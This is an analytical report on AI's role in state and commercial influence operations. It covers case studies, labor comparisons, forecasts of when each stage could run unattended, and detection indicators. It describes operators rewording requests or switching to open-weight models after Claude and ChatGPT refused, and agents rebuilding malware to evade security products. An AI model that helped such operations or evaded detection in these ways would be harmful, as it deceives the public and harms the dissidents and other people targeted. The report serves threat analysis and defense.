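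- spread and amplify negative comments about her;
- attack her position on immigration, partly through emails to politicians from supposed foreign residents;
- stir up complaints about the cost of living;
- accuse her of far-right sympathies;
- direct anger at American tariffs;
- post favorable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help, but somebody carried out most of the plan anyway. The status report that the user brought back at the end of the month covered the first five parts. OpenAI couldn't see whether people or another model had worked out the details.

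Almost nobody saw the campaign's posts. Its hashtag, which translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont", appeared in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically drew no engagement. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the campaign's videos on one YouTube channel had more than four views. In November the accounts switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, so the first version had apparently not been properly checked. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

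No source gives the number of people who worked on this campaign, but labor wasn't the bottleneck. A hundred more workers, or a hundred agents, would only have posted more memes from accounts that the platforms were removing.

The same teams may have got more from their labor when they harassed individuals. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted his account, but not that the complaints were the cause. The user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. This work takes sustained attention to one person. That used to require staff, but an AI agent with a good memory could increasingly provide it.

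Russia has a smaller network that also relies heavily on human labor. Journalists identified more than 60 Russian operatives through leaked documents from Politology, the Wagner successor, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). Other investigators found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude. Its operatives recruited journalists, paid local outlets and worked with political figures, so many of them handled distribution and would have been needed even if software had done all the planning.

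### One instruction file and hundreds of sessions

A single user did far more with Claude on behalf of officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Anthropic linked the user to the officials with high confidence. The user had set up an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, with a master file that gave it the same mission in hundreds of sessions, to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". With this arrangement the user ran five lines of work at once:

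- a network of about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts;
- a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports;
- testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, written so that neither speech mentioned the UAE;
- profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament and of prominent journalists;
- dossiers on UN investigators who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

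The file served the same purpose as the daily instructions IRA managers handed out. Somebody wrote down the mission once, and every later session started from it. Of the exposed operations, this one comes closest to the prediction that people will only set goals.

It still falls well short. The user chose the events to respond to and prepared material for delivery to senior officials. The testimony needed two people willing to read it out. Anthropic lists the testimony as delivered in its summary of trends, but writes in the case study that it could not confirm the testimony had reached its audience. The user also funded the social media network, so paid people may have been behind some of the 300 accounts.

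Thin supervision may also have led to a mistake. On June 4, 2026, accounts in the network posted nearly identical graphics about Sudan under one hashtag, which made the coordination easy to see. A careful editor would presumably have stopped that, although operations with plenty of staff have made the same mistake.

### A shared agent and a committee

The Iranian exile network aligned with the MEK automated at least as much but kept more people. At least four of its users worked for the group's official media outlets. They shared Viktor, an agent platform built on Claude, in which each workspace had its own lasting memory. Over time the staff added approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. One of them loaded the MEK's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session.

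The network also did research that would have taken a small team months. While impersonating the activist whose Telegram account it had copied, it went through about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. At one minute per message, reading them alone would have taken one person about five months of full-time work.

Even so, content correctors passed the output to managers, and a dedicated committee gave approval. Anthropic doesn't give the committee's size or say whether it approved every item. The reviewers probably cared at least partly about the party line. Most of the output replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". A fluent writer who didn't know the rule would get that wrong, but a memory file can store the rule, and then nobody has to check for it by hand.

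Anthropic saw no committee in the Emirati campaign, so publishing doesn't technically require one. It is unknown whether a committee improves the results, because neither operation has confirmed figures for authentic engagement. The exile network also had more reason to be careful, because it was holding live conversations in a real person's name, and one odd reply could have exposed the impersonation to someone who knew him.

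### Planning without planners

Claude took over writing planning documents at three Iranian state institutions, while people still did much of the other work. The institutions were a government organization for cultural relations abroad, a cultural observatory, and one that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Anthropic banned one account at each. The users had Claude produce campaign plans, doctrine manuals, persona systems and target databases. For one ministry, it also wrote a nine-part foreign influence program and complete plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

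Anthropic believes that a fully staffed program office would otherwise have had to write all this. That seems a fair description of the volume, but some of the documents might never have existed if people had had to write them, so the labor saved is probably smaller. A working campaign also takes much more than a manual. The Mashhad group still ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists in several provinces repackaged the security services' public reports under assumed identities, and it paid to spread the results through more than 100 channels.

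This division of labor is almost the reverse of a swarm, in which people set the goals and agents do everything else. Planning documents were easy to hand over to AI because writing them required no accounts, audience or permission from a platform.

### People, accounts and output compared

The table sets the cases side by side, with the IRA for comparison. A dash means that no usable figure exists.

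| Operation | People known | Accounts | Output | Accounts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRA's American desk | 80–90 in 2016 | Hundreds | About 120 items per worker per day, by quota | 16, by quota |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | 300 in one province (operator's claim) | Thousands, across the program (operator's claim) | Over 50,000 posts on Western platforms by one unit (operator's claim) | — |
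| Campaign for Emirati officials | 1 | About 300 | Hundreds of sessions | 300 |
| Iranian exile network | At least 4, plus a committee | — | Profiles of dozens of people, plus posts and videos | — |
| Iranian state institutions | 3, plus dozens of activists | — | Plans, manuals and content in six languages | — |
| Malaysian election platform | — | Just over 1,000 | A fake news site and several dossiers | — |
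| French network of fake news sites | — | Over 320 | At least 8,913 articles | — |
| Kenyan political tweets | 1 | — | Batches of 50 tweets | — |
| Bangladeshi fake news | 1 | — | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | — |
| Russian state media desks | 4 | The outlets' own channels | — | — |
| Dark Clark | Several operators, plus hired researchers | — | More than 60 articles from its research center | — |

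Only the Emirati campaign has a count of both people and accounts for the same group, and even that ratio is uncertain because "one person" means one user of Claude. An AI company doesn't see colleagues who never log in, contractors who run the accounts or officials who phone with instructions. If the Emirati user was paying ten other people to run the accounts, the ratio would fall from 300 accounts per person to about 27, not far above the IRA's sixteen.

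The Chinese figures can't be used to calculate the number of accounts per operator, because the 300 operators belong to one province and the accounts apparently belong to the whole program. If all the accounts had belonged to that province, and there had been 9,000 of them, each operator would have had 30.

Accounts also differ in how much work they take. Software can use a thousand accounts to add views to a politician's posts, while one account that impersonates an activist in live conversation may need someone watching it all day. The person supervising that single account could be getting more from AI than someone running 300 accounts that post the same graphic. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of human supervision, since Claude was already choosing what to like for about 100 accounts in 2025.

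### What hackers and police kept for themselves

Anthropic's September 2026 report also covers hacking and surveillance, where agents do more of the work. AI agents did nearly all the work in one theft of login credentials, which spanned more than 40 organizations and took about 34 hours. A Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security products detected its tools and rebuild any that were detected. The operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

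People still selected targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from what the agents had stolen. Anthropic describes these as the decisions that matter most to the people involved. If that is right, hackers kept these decisions for themselves partly by choice, and not only because of the agents' limits. There were exceptions, such as a Chinese-speaking group whose thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule with no person involved.

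Hacking is easier to automate than influence because its results are easier to check. A password works or it doesn't, so an agent can learn from each attempt. The operator of an influence campaign may wait weeks to find out whether anyone changed their mind, or may never find out. Likes and views are available at once, but some come from the operation's own accounts. An agent told to maximize them could succeed without reaching any real readers, so someone has to watch for this. But a bad post usually does less damage to an operation than a failed break-in, which can alert the victim, so propagandists can supervise each action less closely.

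Google's reports also suggest that agents have spread quickly. In late 2025, its analysts had not seen state-backed hackers or influence operators achieve breakthrough capabilities, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described threat actors increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous groups of agents. This covers threat actors in general, so it is only weak evidence about influence operations.

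The largest reported staff cut is in surveillance. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In the case study, one operator ran four streams of work, giving the assistant sources in several languages and getting back dossiers in a fixed format on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Presbyterians. "They're effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*.

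This is good evidence that a security bureaucracy can cut its number of analysts, but Anthropic gives no headcount for either period and doesn't explain how it learned the unit's earlier size. Not all such systems replace a whole department. A Chinese contractor's automated pipeline turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into government briefings, work that a couple of analysts could have done.

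Surveillance reports, unlike propaganda, go to officials who asked for them, so the unit writing them needs no fake accounts, following or editor's consent. Nearly all of its work is reading and writing. The same is true of planning, target research and some of the measurement in an influence operation, so the teams doing that work should shrink in much the same way. The comparison doesn't hold for distribution, which can depend on fake accounts, a following or an editor's consent.

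Somebody may still have to read what the software produces. If the religious affairs office turns out 3,000 investigations a month and an official spends ten minutes on each, the reading takes 500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about three people. The office might well skip it, because the people harmed by a mistake in a dossier are in no position to complain.

### Why people remain

Model errors are the reason most likely to disappear. A current model would probably have caught the awkward Japanese hashtag, and it can check most posts for wrong names or leftover instructions. Political judgment is harder, because a post can be fluent and accurate and still embarrass the client. Models should get better at this too, especially when they have a file of the client's preferences.

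People also step in when a model refuses a request. ChatGPT refused to plan the Takaichi campaign and, in a separate case, to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Russian operation in the Central African Republic. The operator there switched to anonymous sources, and the builders of the Malaysian platform reworded their requests. For each workaround, someone had to notice the refusal and decide what to do, which probably took only minutes at a time.

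A more capable model won't necessarily refuse less. A good enough open-weight model would remove this reason, and Klein told Axios that he had seen operators move to such models when Anthropic's safeguards caused too much friction. Yet the Chinese company behind the campaign against data centers used ChatGPT when it could have used a Chinese model, and OpenAI couldn't establish why. The refusals evidently weren't enough to make that company switch.

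Secrecy is mostly a reason to employ fewer people. Employees leak, as the IRA, GoLaxy and Politology all found. Replacing them with AI agents removes the risk that a disgruntled employee will go to a journalist, but an agent that runs on an American company's servers leaves a record there. The Emirati user's master file named the senior officials who were to receive the work, and the Iranian users mentioned their institutions and job titles to Claude. A more careful operator would share such details only with trusted people, and the Russian coordinator in Bangui seems to have done most of the planning offline. Anthropic inferred this from reused templates, though, so convenience could also explain it. Running a capable model on the operator's own machines would remove most of the reason to keep planning away from software.

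Client approval will last longer because it depends on who has authority and who takes the blame. An official whose career is at risk may want to see what goes out even if the agents never make a mistake. In the exile network, staff repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract", which suggests someone was entitled to check the work.

How long this takes depends on what the client approves. Suppose three committee members each spend two minutes on every post. A hundred posts a day would take them ten hours, and 10,000 posts would take 1,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 125 people. If one person instead approves the agents' instructions once a month and reads a sample of 50 posts a day, the daily work takes less than two hours at any volume. The Emirati campaign seems to have worked more like this. Better models would make clients more willing to work this way, since they have to trust the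 agents to follow the instructions. The client would still have to decide what the instructions should include.

Bureaucratic habit can keep people in their jobs after there is no practical reason to keep them. Musser gave the example of a department whose budget depends on its headcount, but a manager who is judged on reports will also want more reports. The Chinese operation Sneer Review was already using ChatGPT for internal work in 2025, according to Connecticut Public (2025), and the Central African radio station later used Claude to manage its personnel. When writing takes less effort, it is also easier to exaggerate, and Lautman notes that Dark Clark's operators did so. Superiors may respond by adding people to check the claims.

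The Turkish and French companies that sold influence in 2026 seem to fit Musser's point that private firms face more pressure to cut costs, but nobody has published their headcounts. The Chinese religious affairs unit went from many teams to one office without a profit motive, so state bureaucracies evidently don't keep every job out of habit.

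## How long each human task is likely to last

Any date for the end of these jobs is a forecast, and earlier forecasts about AI and influence operations can now be checked against what happened. The most detailed is the Stanford Internet Observatory report that Josh Goldstein and five co-authors published in January 2023 after a workshop with 30 experts.

### What researchers expected in January 2023

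Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues described their technical projections as "not intended as explicit forecasts". But *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a short summary of their report, concluded that language models would be useful to propagandists and would probably transform online influence operations. The full report listed seven expected changes.

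| Expected change | What happened | First clear case |
|---|---|---|
| More, and more varied, people run operations | True. One person in rural Bangladesh could mass-produce invented news | 2026 |
| Firms that sell influence become more important | Partly. Several firms automated their work, but nobody has measured their share of the market | 2025 |
| Automated writing makes campaigns larger | True. DC Weekly's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level | 2023 |
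| Testing messages across platforms gets cheaper | No clear case among the exposed operations | — |
| New tactics appear, such as one-on-one chat | True on a small scale. An Iranian exile network held live conversations as a real activist | 2026 |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | True in experiments, unproven in real operations | 2025 |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Mixed. Rewriting hid copied text, but AI companies can now see operators at work | 2023 |

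The paper's predictions about what operators would produce were more accurate than its predictions about how readers would respond. None of the predictions had dates, which made them easier to get right. The first clear cases came from eight months to more than three years later.

The co-authors also expected language models to remove the need for risky shortcuts such as plagiarism and hiring freelancers, but this prediction has done badly. Invented journalists at a Russian military intelligence front had been caught plagiarizing each other, and freelancers whom the IRA later hired had exposed its fake outlet. Yet in 2026 the Burke Institute was still copying articles, and Dark Clark was still hiring researchers who didn't know whom they worked for, even though both operations had ChatGPT. They presumably wanted reputations and local contacts, which a model can't generate.

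In 2023, Musser expected most campaigns to keep a human reviewer, but at least two appear to be exceptions. Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted the same year that demand for false content would stay small, and the low engagement of most exposed operations is consistent with that.

### Four delays between a model and a working operation

A human task doesn't end on the day a model can do it. Four delays come first:

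- the capability delay, until the best model can do the task reliably enough;
- the open-weight lag, until a model that anyone can download can do it too;
- the adoption delay, until operators set the model up and trust it;
- the defense delay, until the results survive platforms, editors and others who try to stop them.

Adding the four durations to today's date gives an estimate, which will tend to be slightly late because operators can start with a closed model while open ones catch up. The open-weight lag is zero wherever open models are already good enough or closed ones don't refuse.

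The estimates below are for an ordinary operation, meaning a firm or government office with a few dozen staff at most, normal software skills and publicly available models. A stage counts as unattended if people spend no more than two hours a week on it for three months and the results are no worse than before. The most capable operators will reach that point sooner.

### How long a task agents can complete

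METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone.

Time horizons have grown faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra considered her prediction much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

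METR warned that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where software can check the answer, but they were weaker at judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

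Influence work includes both short tasks repeated many times and single long tasks. METR treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, a week of replying to comments is a four-minute task done many times, so its total length stopped being an obstacle to automation long ago. Keeping an editor's trust for six months is a single long task, and no software can score it along the way.

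Agents also do worse in real workplaces than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's own researchers use them. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. A propagandist's standard may be much lower, as the Bangladeshi operator's was.

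The forecast depends heavily on the size of this gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80 percent reliability, benchmarks implied a horizon 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best models on September 1, Naam's benchmark-based figure was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, so the internal estimate was about 12 minutes. That could be too low, because some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

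Suppose an agent has to handle a 40-hour working week between a supervisor's checks. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that pace, starting from 26.7 hours, the best models would have passed 40 hours in November 2026. Starting from 12 minutes, they would need 7.6 more doublings, which would take until spring 2029. At the slower pace Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, models starting from 12 minutes would reach 40 hours in about 2031.

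Errors in METR's measurements make much less difference. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling, that would shift the estimates by only about five months.

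### How far behind open-weight models are

An operator can avoid a closed model's refusals by using an open-weight model, which is usually less capable. For short posts, operators don't have to wait for better open-weight models, since experiments by Williams and colleagues showed that an open-weight model could already pass for a human writer in 2024.

Open models probably lag further behind in the harder parts of an influence operation, which involve many steps and resistance from people or platforms. The estimates below assume a six-month lag for these parts, based on judgment rather than measurement.

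The forecast doesn't depend much on this figure. Even a one-year lag would move the dates for the five stages it affects by only six months.

### How quickly operators adopt new tools

In May 2024, OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five, all of which mixed AI-generated content with other material. By April 2025, Anthropic had found a firm that let Claude decide which posts its accounts should like or share. In 2026, Anthropic found operations that kept their instructions in persistent memory files. Comparing dates like these with the release dates of models that could do each task gives a rough estimate of how long operators take to adopt a new capability.

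| Work handed to a model | When a model could plausibly do it | First documented use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting news articles | May 2020, with GPT-3 | September 2023 | 40 months |
| Deciding what each account likes or shares | March 2023, with GPT-4 | April 2025 | 25 months |
| Working from lasting instructions and memory | During 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 | Roughly a year or less |

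The delay seems to be shrinking, but three cases are thin evidence. The middle column relies on judgment. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 at first. The dates of documented use are when someone exposed an operation or published its details, so operators may have started earlier. AI companies have also become better at looking for these operations.

Hacking is a useful comparison. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used agents to carry out attacks autonomously. Ten months later, it reported that this approach had spread to every class of hacker it investigated, helped by software that anyone could download. Influence operators are starting to share methods too, and one was building a course to teach others a workflow based on Claude.

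Operators don't need the newest models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, the Fable or Mythos models, possibly because they have stronger safeguards. It seems reasonable to expect an ordinary operation to take six to twelve months to adopt a tool that already works elsewhere, but it will take longer to stop requiring a manager's approval.

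### How much time defenses add

Defenses add almost no delay to the automation of planning, target research, measurement and supervision. These tasks happen in private, and the only outsider who can interfere is the company that provides the model.

Of the four tasks, accounts and distribution have the least certain timeline because platforms and editors keep adapting. A believable account also has to survive for months, and nobody publishes how many do.

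Influence operators may find it harder than hackers to stay ahead of detection. Anthropic argues that Russian spies who use agents to rebuild detected malware can, at least in theory, outpace defenders. But those spies can check whether ordinary security products detect a tool before using it. An influence operator can't test an account against a platform's detection system beforehand, and usually learns that the account was detectable by losing it. Platforms can also use better models to look for coordination, so a method that works one year may fail the next.

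### Estimates for the eight stages

The estimates in the next two tables are this report's own judgments. The first table gives a central guess for each delay, in months from December 2026.

| Stage | Capability | Open-weight lag | Adoption | Defenses | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Early 2027 |
| Target research | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Mid-2027 |
| Measurement | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | Autumn 2027 |
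| Posting and conversation | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Autumn 2028 |
| Planning | 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 | End of 2028 |
| Accounts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | End of 2029 |
| Supervision | 24 | 6 | 24 | 0 | Mid-2031 |
| Distribution | 24 | 6 | 12 | 36 | Mid-2033 |

For each stage, the second table gives a range of years and the probability that an ordinary operation will first be able to automate the stage within that range. A range that begins in 2026 includes the possibility that an ordinary operation already can. Most of the remaining probability is on later years, but for accounts, supervision and distribution, some of it is on this never happening.

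| Stage | Range | Probability | Chance by end of 2030 | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2026–2027 | 90% | 98% | How much harm a bad post does |
| Target research | 2026–2028 | 90% | 96% | How many errors the client will tolerate |
| Measurement | 2026–2028 | 85% | 93% | Whether clients accept counts of views and likes |
| Posting and conversation | 2027–2029 | 75% | 88% | Whether platforms can detect coordinated replies |
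| Planning | 2027–2030 | 75% | 85% | Whether agents learn judgment that nobody can score |
| Accounts | 2027–2031 | 65% | 60% | How long believable accounts survive |
| Supervision | 2028–2033 | 60% | 45% | Whether clients stop approving individual items |
| Distribution | 2029–2035 | 55% | 30% | Whether editors and partners insist on knowing whom they deal with |

Content review is likely to be the first human task to end, because some operations already publish without it. This estimate assumes expendable accounts. If one wrong sentence could expose a valuable persona, people may keep reviewing its posts until about 2029.

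Target research and measurement are mostly reading, counting and writing reports. A Chinese intelligence unit has already cut many teams of analysts to one office, and the Malaysian platform's dashboards counted likes and views automatically. Measurement would take far longer to automate if it had to show that people had changed their minds, but few operations measured that even when they had staff.

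Posting depends more on keeping hundreds of conversations consistent and hiding the connection between them than on writing. Agents with lasting memory will probably soon be able to keep the conversations consistent. Hiding the connection is harder, as the USC simulation suggested.

Claude already writes campaign plans, but a model working unsupervised must also notice when a plan is failing and choose a better one. METR's results on judgment suggest that models are close to adequate at this but not yet dependable. A client who mainly wants an impressive document may not notice that the planning is unreliable, in which case human planners would no longer be needed a year or more sooner.

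Software can already register accounts and handle their routine upkeep. The 18-month defense delay is a guess about how long it will take before believable accounts usually last long enough to justify the effort of creating them. The delay could be much shorter if platforms cut enforcement, or indefinite if they introduce strict identity checks that work.

Supervision has the longest adoption delay because clients have to accept less control. An Emirati campaign already ran hundreds of sessions from one file of instructions, but one person still chose which events to respond to. The 24-month capability delay is a compromise between the benchmark trend, which implies that agents can already handle a week's work, and the workplace data, which point to 2029 or later.

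Distribution is likely to need human labor the longest because its tasks are long and depend on people who can refuse. Agents can already do much of the pitching, but the whole stage also requires spending money sensibly and keeping partners for months, even after some become suspicious. If small outlets continue to accept unknown writers by email, an operation that distributes only that way might need no staff by 2028.

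A fully unattended operation requires all eight stages to be automated at once. Multiplying each stage's chance of being automated by the end of 2030 gives about 5 percent, but the stages aren't independent, because the same advances would speed up most of them. The overall chance can't exceed the 30 percent for distribution, and an estimate of around 20 percent seems reasonable.

### Running unattended and reaching people

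An operation that runs by itself may still fail to reach an audience. Of the 22 operations that OpenAI and Anthropic rated in the earlier comparison, three reached Category Four on the Breakout Scale, where mainstream media carry the content. Of the two operations OpenAI exposed in October 2026, one reached Category Four and the other Category Five. In total, five of the 24 operations (21 percent) reached Category Four or higher, and all five involved people.

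Removing those people wouldn't by itself bring more readers. If an ordinary operation could run unattended in 2030, its chance of reaching Category Four would probably still be around one in five. The chance could easily be lower, because some of the five operations depended on local staff. Far fewer than one in five would reach a large audience.

The number of operations could change much more than their success rate. Anthropic observes that autonomy makes hacking attacks cheaper but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so targets that once weren't worth attacking become worthwhile. The same logic would apply to influence operations aimed at a mayoral race or a dispute over a local mine. If automation led to ten times as many operations and the success rate fell by half, five times as many would still break out.

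By 2028 an ordinary operation will probably be able to write, post, research its targets and produce reports with little human help. But it could still reach almost nobody, like many of the operations that have been exposed.

### If progress is much faster or much slower

AI may be speeding up its own development. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how firmly it supports the estimate.

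Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people, less than a year away. Even if the capability delay were zero for every stage today, the central dates would move only two years earlier, from mid-2031 to mid-2029 for supervision and from mid-2033 to mid-2031 for distribution. For the dates to move further, the other delays would have to shrink too, which might happen because a very capable agent could set up its own tools and win a client's trust sooner. There is perhaps a 15 percent chance that an ordinary operation could run all eight stages unattended by the end of 2028.

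The case for slower change relies on the workplace evidence. If agents start from 12 minutes and improve at the older pace, they won't handle a week of unsupervised work until 2031. That would extend human supervision to late 2033 and human distribution work to late 2035. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from benchmark trends, which would extend both further.

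Progress could also remain uneven. Developers can improve models most easily on tasks that software can grade, and software can't grade whether a stranger has come to trust a persona. Agents might therefore become excellent programmers and researchers while remaining mediocre at running a campaign. This would hardly change the dates for content, target research and measurement, because current models already do that work. There is perhaps a 25 percent chance that ordinary operations will still need regular human work on distribution in 2040.

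## What would show that the human limit is going

The estimated dates for the eight stages run from early 2027 to mid-2033, and evidence could show well before those dates that the estimates are too early or too late. But it is hard to tell an operation that needs fewer people from one that has hidden its staff, hired contractors or posted more.

### Seven indicators

The table lists seven indicators in the order they would probably appear. The thresholds are judgments. The last column ranks the indicators from 1 (hardest to misread) to 7 (easiest to misread).

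| Indicator | Who can measure it | Reading in late 2026 | Threshold for a real shift | What else could cause it | Hard to misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts per operator | AI companies and platforms together, courts, leaks | 16 at the IRA, up to 300 in the Emirati campaign | 200 accounts that hold conversations per full-time worker, for three months, in three operations | Uncounted contractors, accounts that only like posts | 4 |
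| Activity outside office hours | Platforms, researchers with time-stamped posts | Chinese and Russian networks still follow the working week | Weekend and holiday replies at 90% of the level expected from ordinary users, for three months | Night shifts, staff in other countries | 6 |
| Long conversations with real people | Messaging platforms, AI companies in part | An unknown number in the Iranian exile network | 10,000 people a month, at least ten exchanges each, with a handful of staff | A large hidden staff, targets that are bots | 2 |
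| Time to rebuild after removal | Platforms | Similar sites within months of DC Weekly's exposure, but no regular figures | Half the real audience back within a week, three times running | Backup accounts, incomplete removals | 5 |
| Price of a believable account | Researchers who make test purchases | About $6 in one Ukrainian case, with survival unknown | Cost per day of survival halves in a year | Weaker enforcement, a glut of SIM cards | 7 |
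| Headcounts | Journalists, courts, intelligence agencies | 80–90 on the IRA's American desk in 2016, over 60 named at Politology | Two organizations halve their staff and keep their output and reach | Budget cuts, outsourcing | 1 |
| High Breakout ratings without a starting audience | Anyone who can trace public posts | At most four of 24 rated operations, all with people at work | Three in a year at Category Four or above, each with under two hours of human work a week | Easy placements in small outlets, luck | 3 |

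The indicators are listed in the order they should appear, based on the estimates for each stage. The first three depend mainly on automating posting and conversation, and the next two on automating accounts. Headcounts should fall once clients accept less supervision. The Breakout indicator comes last because distribution will probably be the last stage to stop depending on human labor.

Most early indicators are easy to misread, so it's better to look for several in the same operation. If an operation has a 10 percent chance of running unattended, and an indicator is three times as likely to appear when it does, seeing that indicator raises the chance to 25 percent. A second, independent indicator of the same strength raises it to 50 percent. But a hidden team of contractors could explain both many accounts per operator and replies at night, so those two together are weaker evidence than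 either one combined with a payroll record.

### Office hours and machine rhythms

Activity that follows office hours has for years been a good clue that an operation has human staff. *Understanding the Communist Party of China's Information Operations* (2021) found that a network Twitter removed in 2020 kept a workday schedule with a lunch break and tweeted much less at weekends. In 2023, according to The Record, Meta described bursts of activity in the Chinese operation Spamouflage that stopped for lunch and supper, Beijing time. The pattern has continued since capable AI agents became available. In February 2026, the Washington think tank FDD found that a pro-Beijing network was still most active during standard business hours in China.

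The pattern in posting times could disappear even if the staff were still there. *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (2020) found that many Russian accounts were already posting at highly regular intervals between 2014 and 2017, probably with scheduling tools. Operators can also choose their hours to suit the audience. *Beyond Content* (2026) found that troll activity on Reddit clustered in the American morning more sharply than ordinary users' activity did.

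Researchers have tested whether post timing reveals human control on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with conflicting results. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that by default triggers a post every 30 minutes, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026). *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) therefore treated irregular posting as a sign that a person was steering the agent. A 44-hour shutdown of the site provided a test, because owners had to log some agents back in by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 percent had irregular posting patterns, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

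*Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, including one that performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for any person. *Autoreflection* (2026) gives ordinary reasons for the irregularity, such as an agent replying to a mention or its owner's laptop shutting down. Irregular posting is therefore only weak evidence of a person, though round-the-clock posting on an exact schedule is strong evidence of software.

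Replies are a better measure than posts, because a scheduling tool can publish at 3 a.m. but can't answer a question asked a minute earlier. People working a night shift can also answer, so the best days to check are long national holidays in the operators' country. Researchers would also have to adjust for how much the audience itself posts on different days. If ordinary users in the same discussions post 80 percent as much on a weekend day as on a weekday, the threshold for the operation would be 72 percent.

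### Conversations, removals and ratings

The threshold for conversations is based on the labor they would require. Ten exchanges at two minutes each take 20 minutes, so conversations with 10,000 people would take about 3,300 hours a month, or 21 full-time workers. An operation that managed this with two or three people would almost certainly be using agents to hold the conversations. This indicator is also the most closely tied to persuasion, since long conversations were what persuaded people in experiments.

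A network's quick return after a removal is harder to interpret because operators prepare for removals. The Chinese company behind the campaign against data centers planned backup accounts, and a network that returns overnight may only be using accounts it had in reserve. Three quick recoveries in a row would be stronger evidence that the human limit is going, particularly if the real audience came back too.

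A falling headcount is the strongest evidence, but only if output and reach hold steady. Job advertisements might show a change sooner than leaked payrolls, for example if a firm stopped advertising for writers and account managers and sought a few programmers instead. Advertisements are weaker evidence, though, because a firm can recruit privately or pass the work to a contractor.

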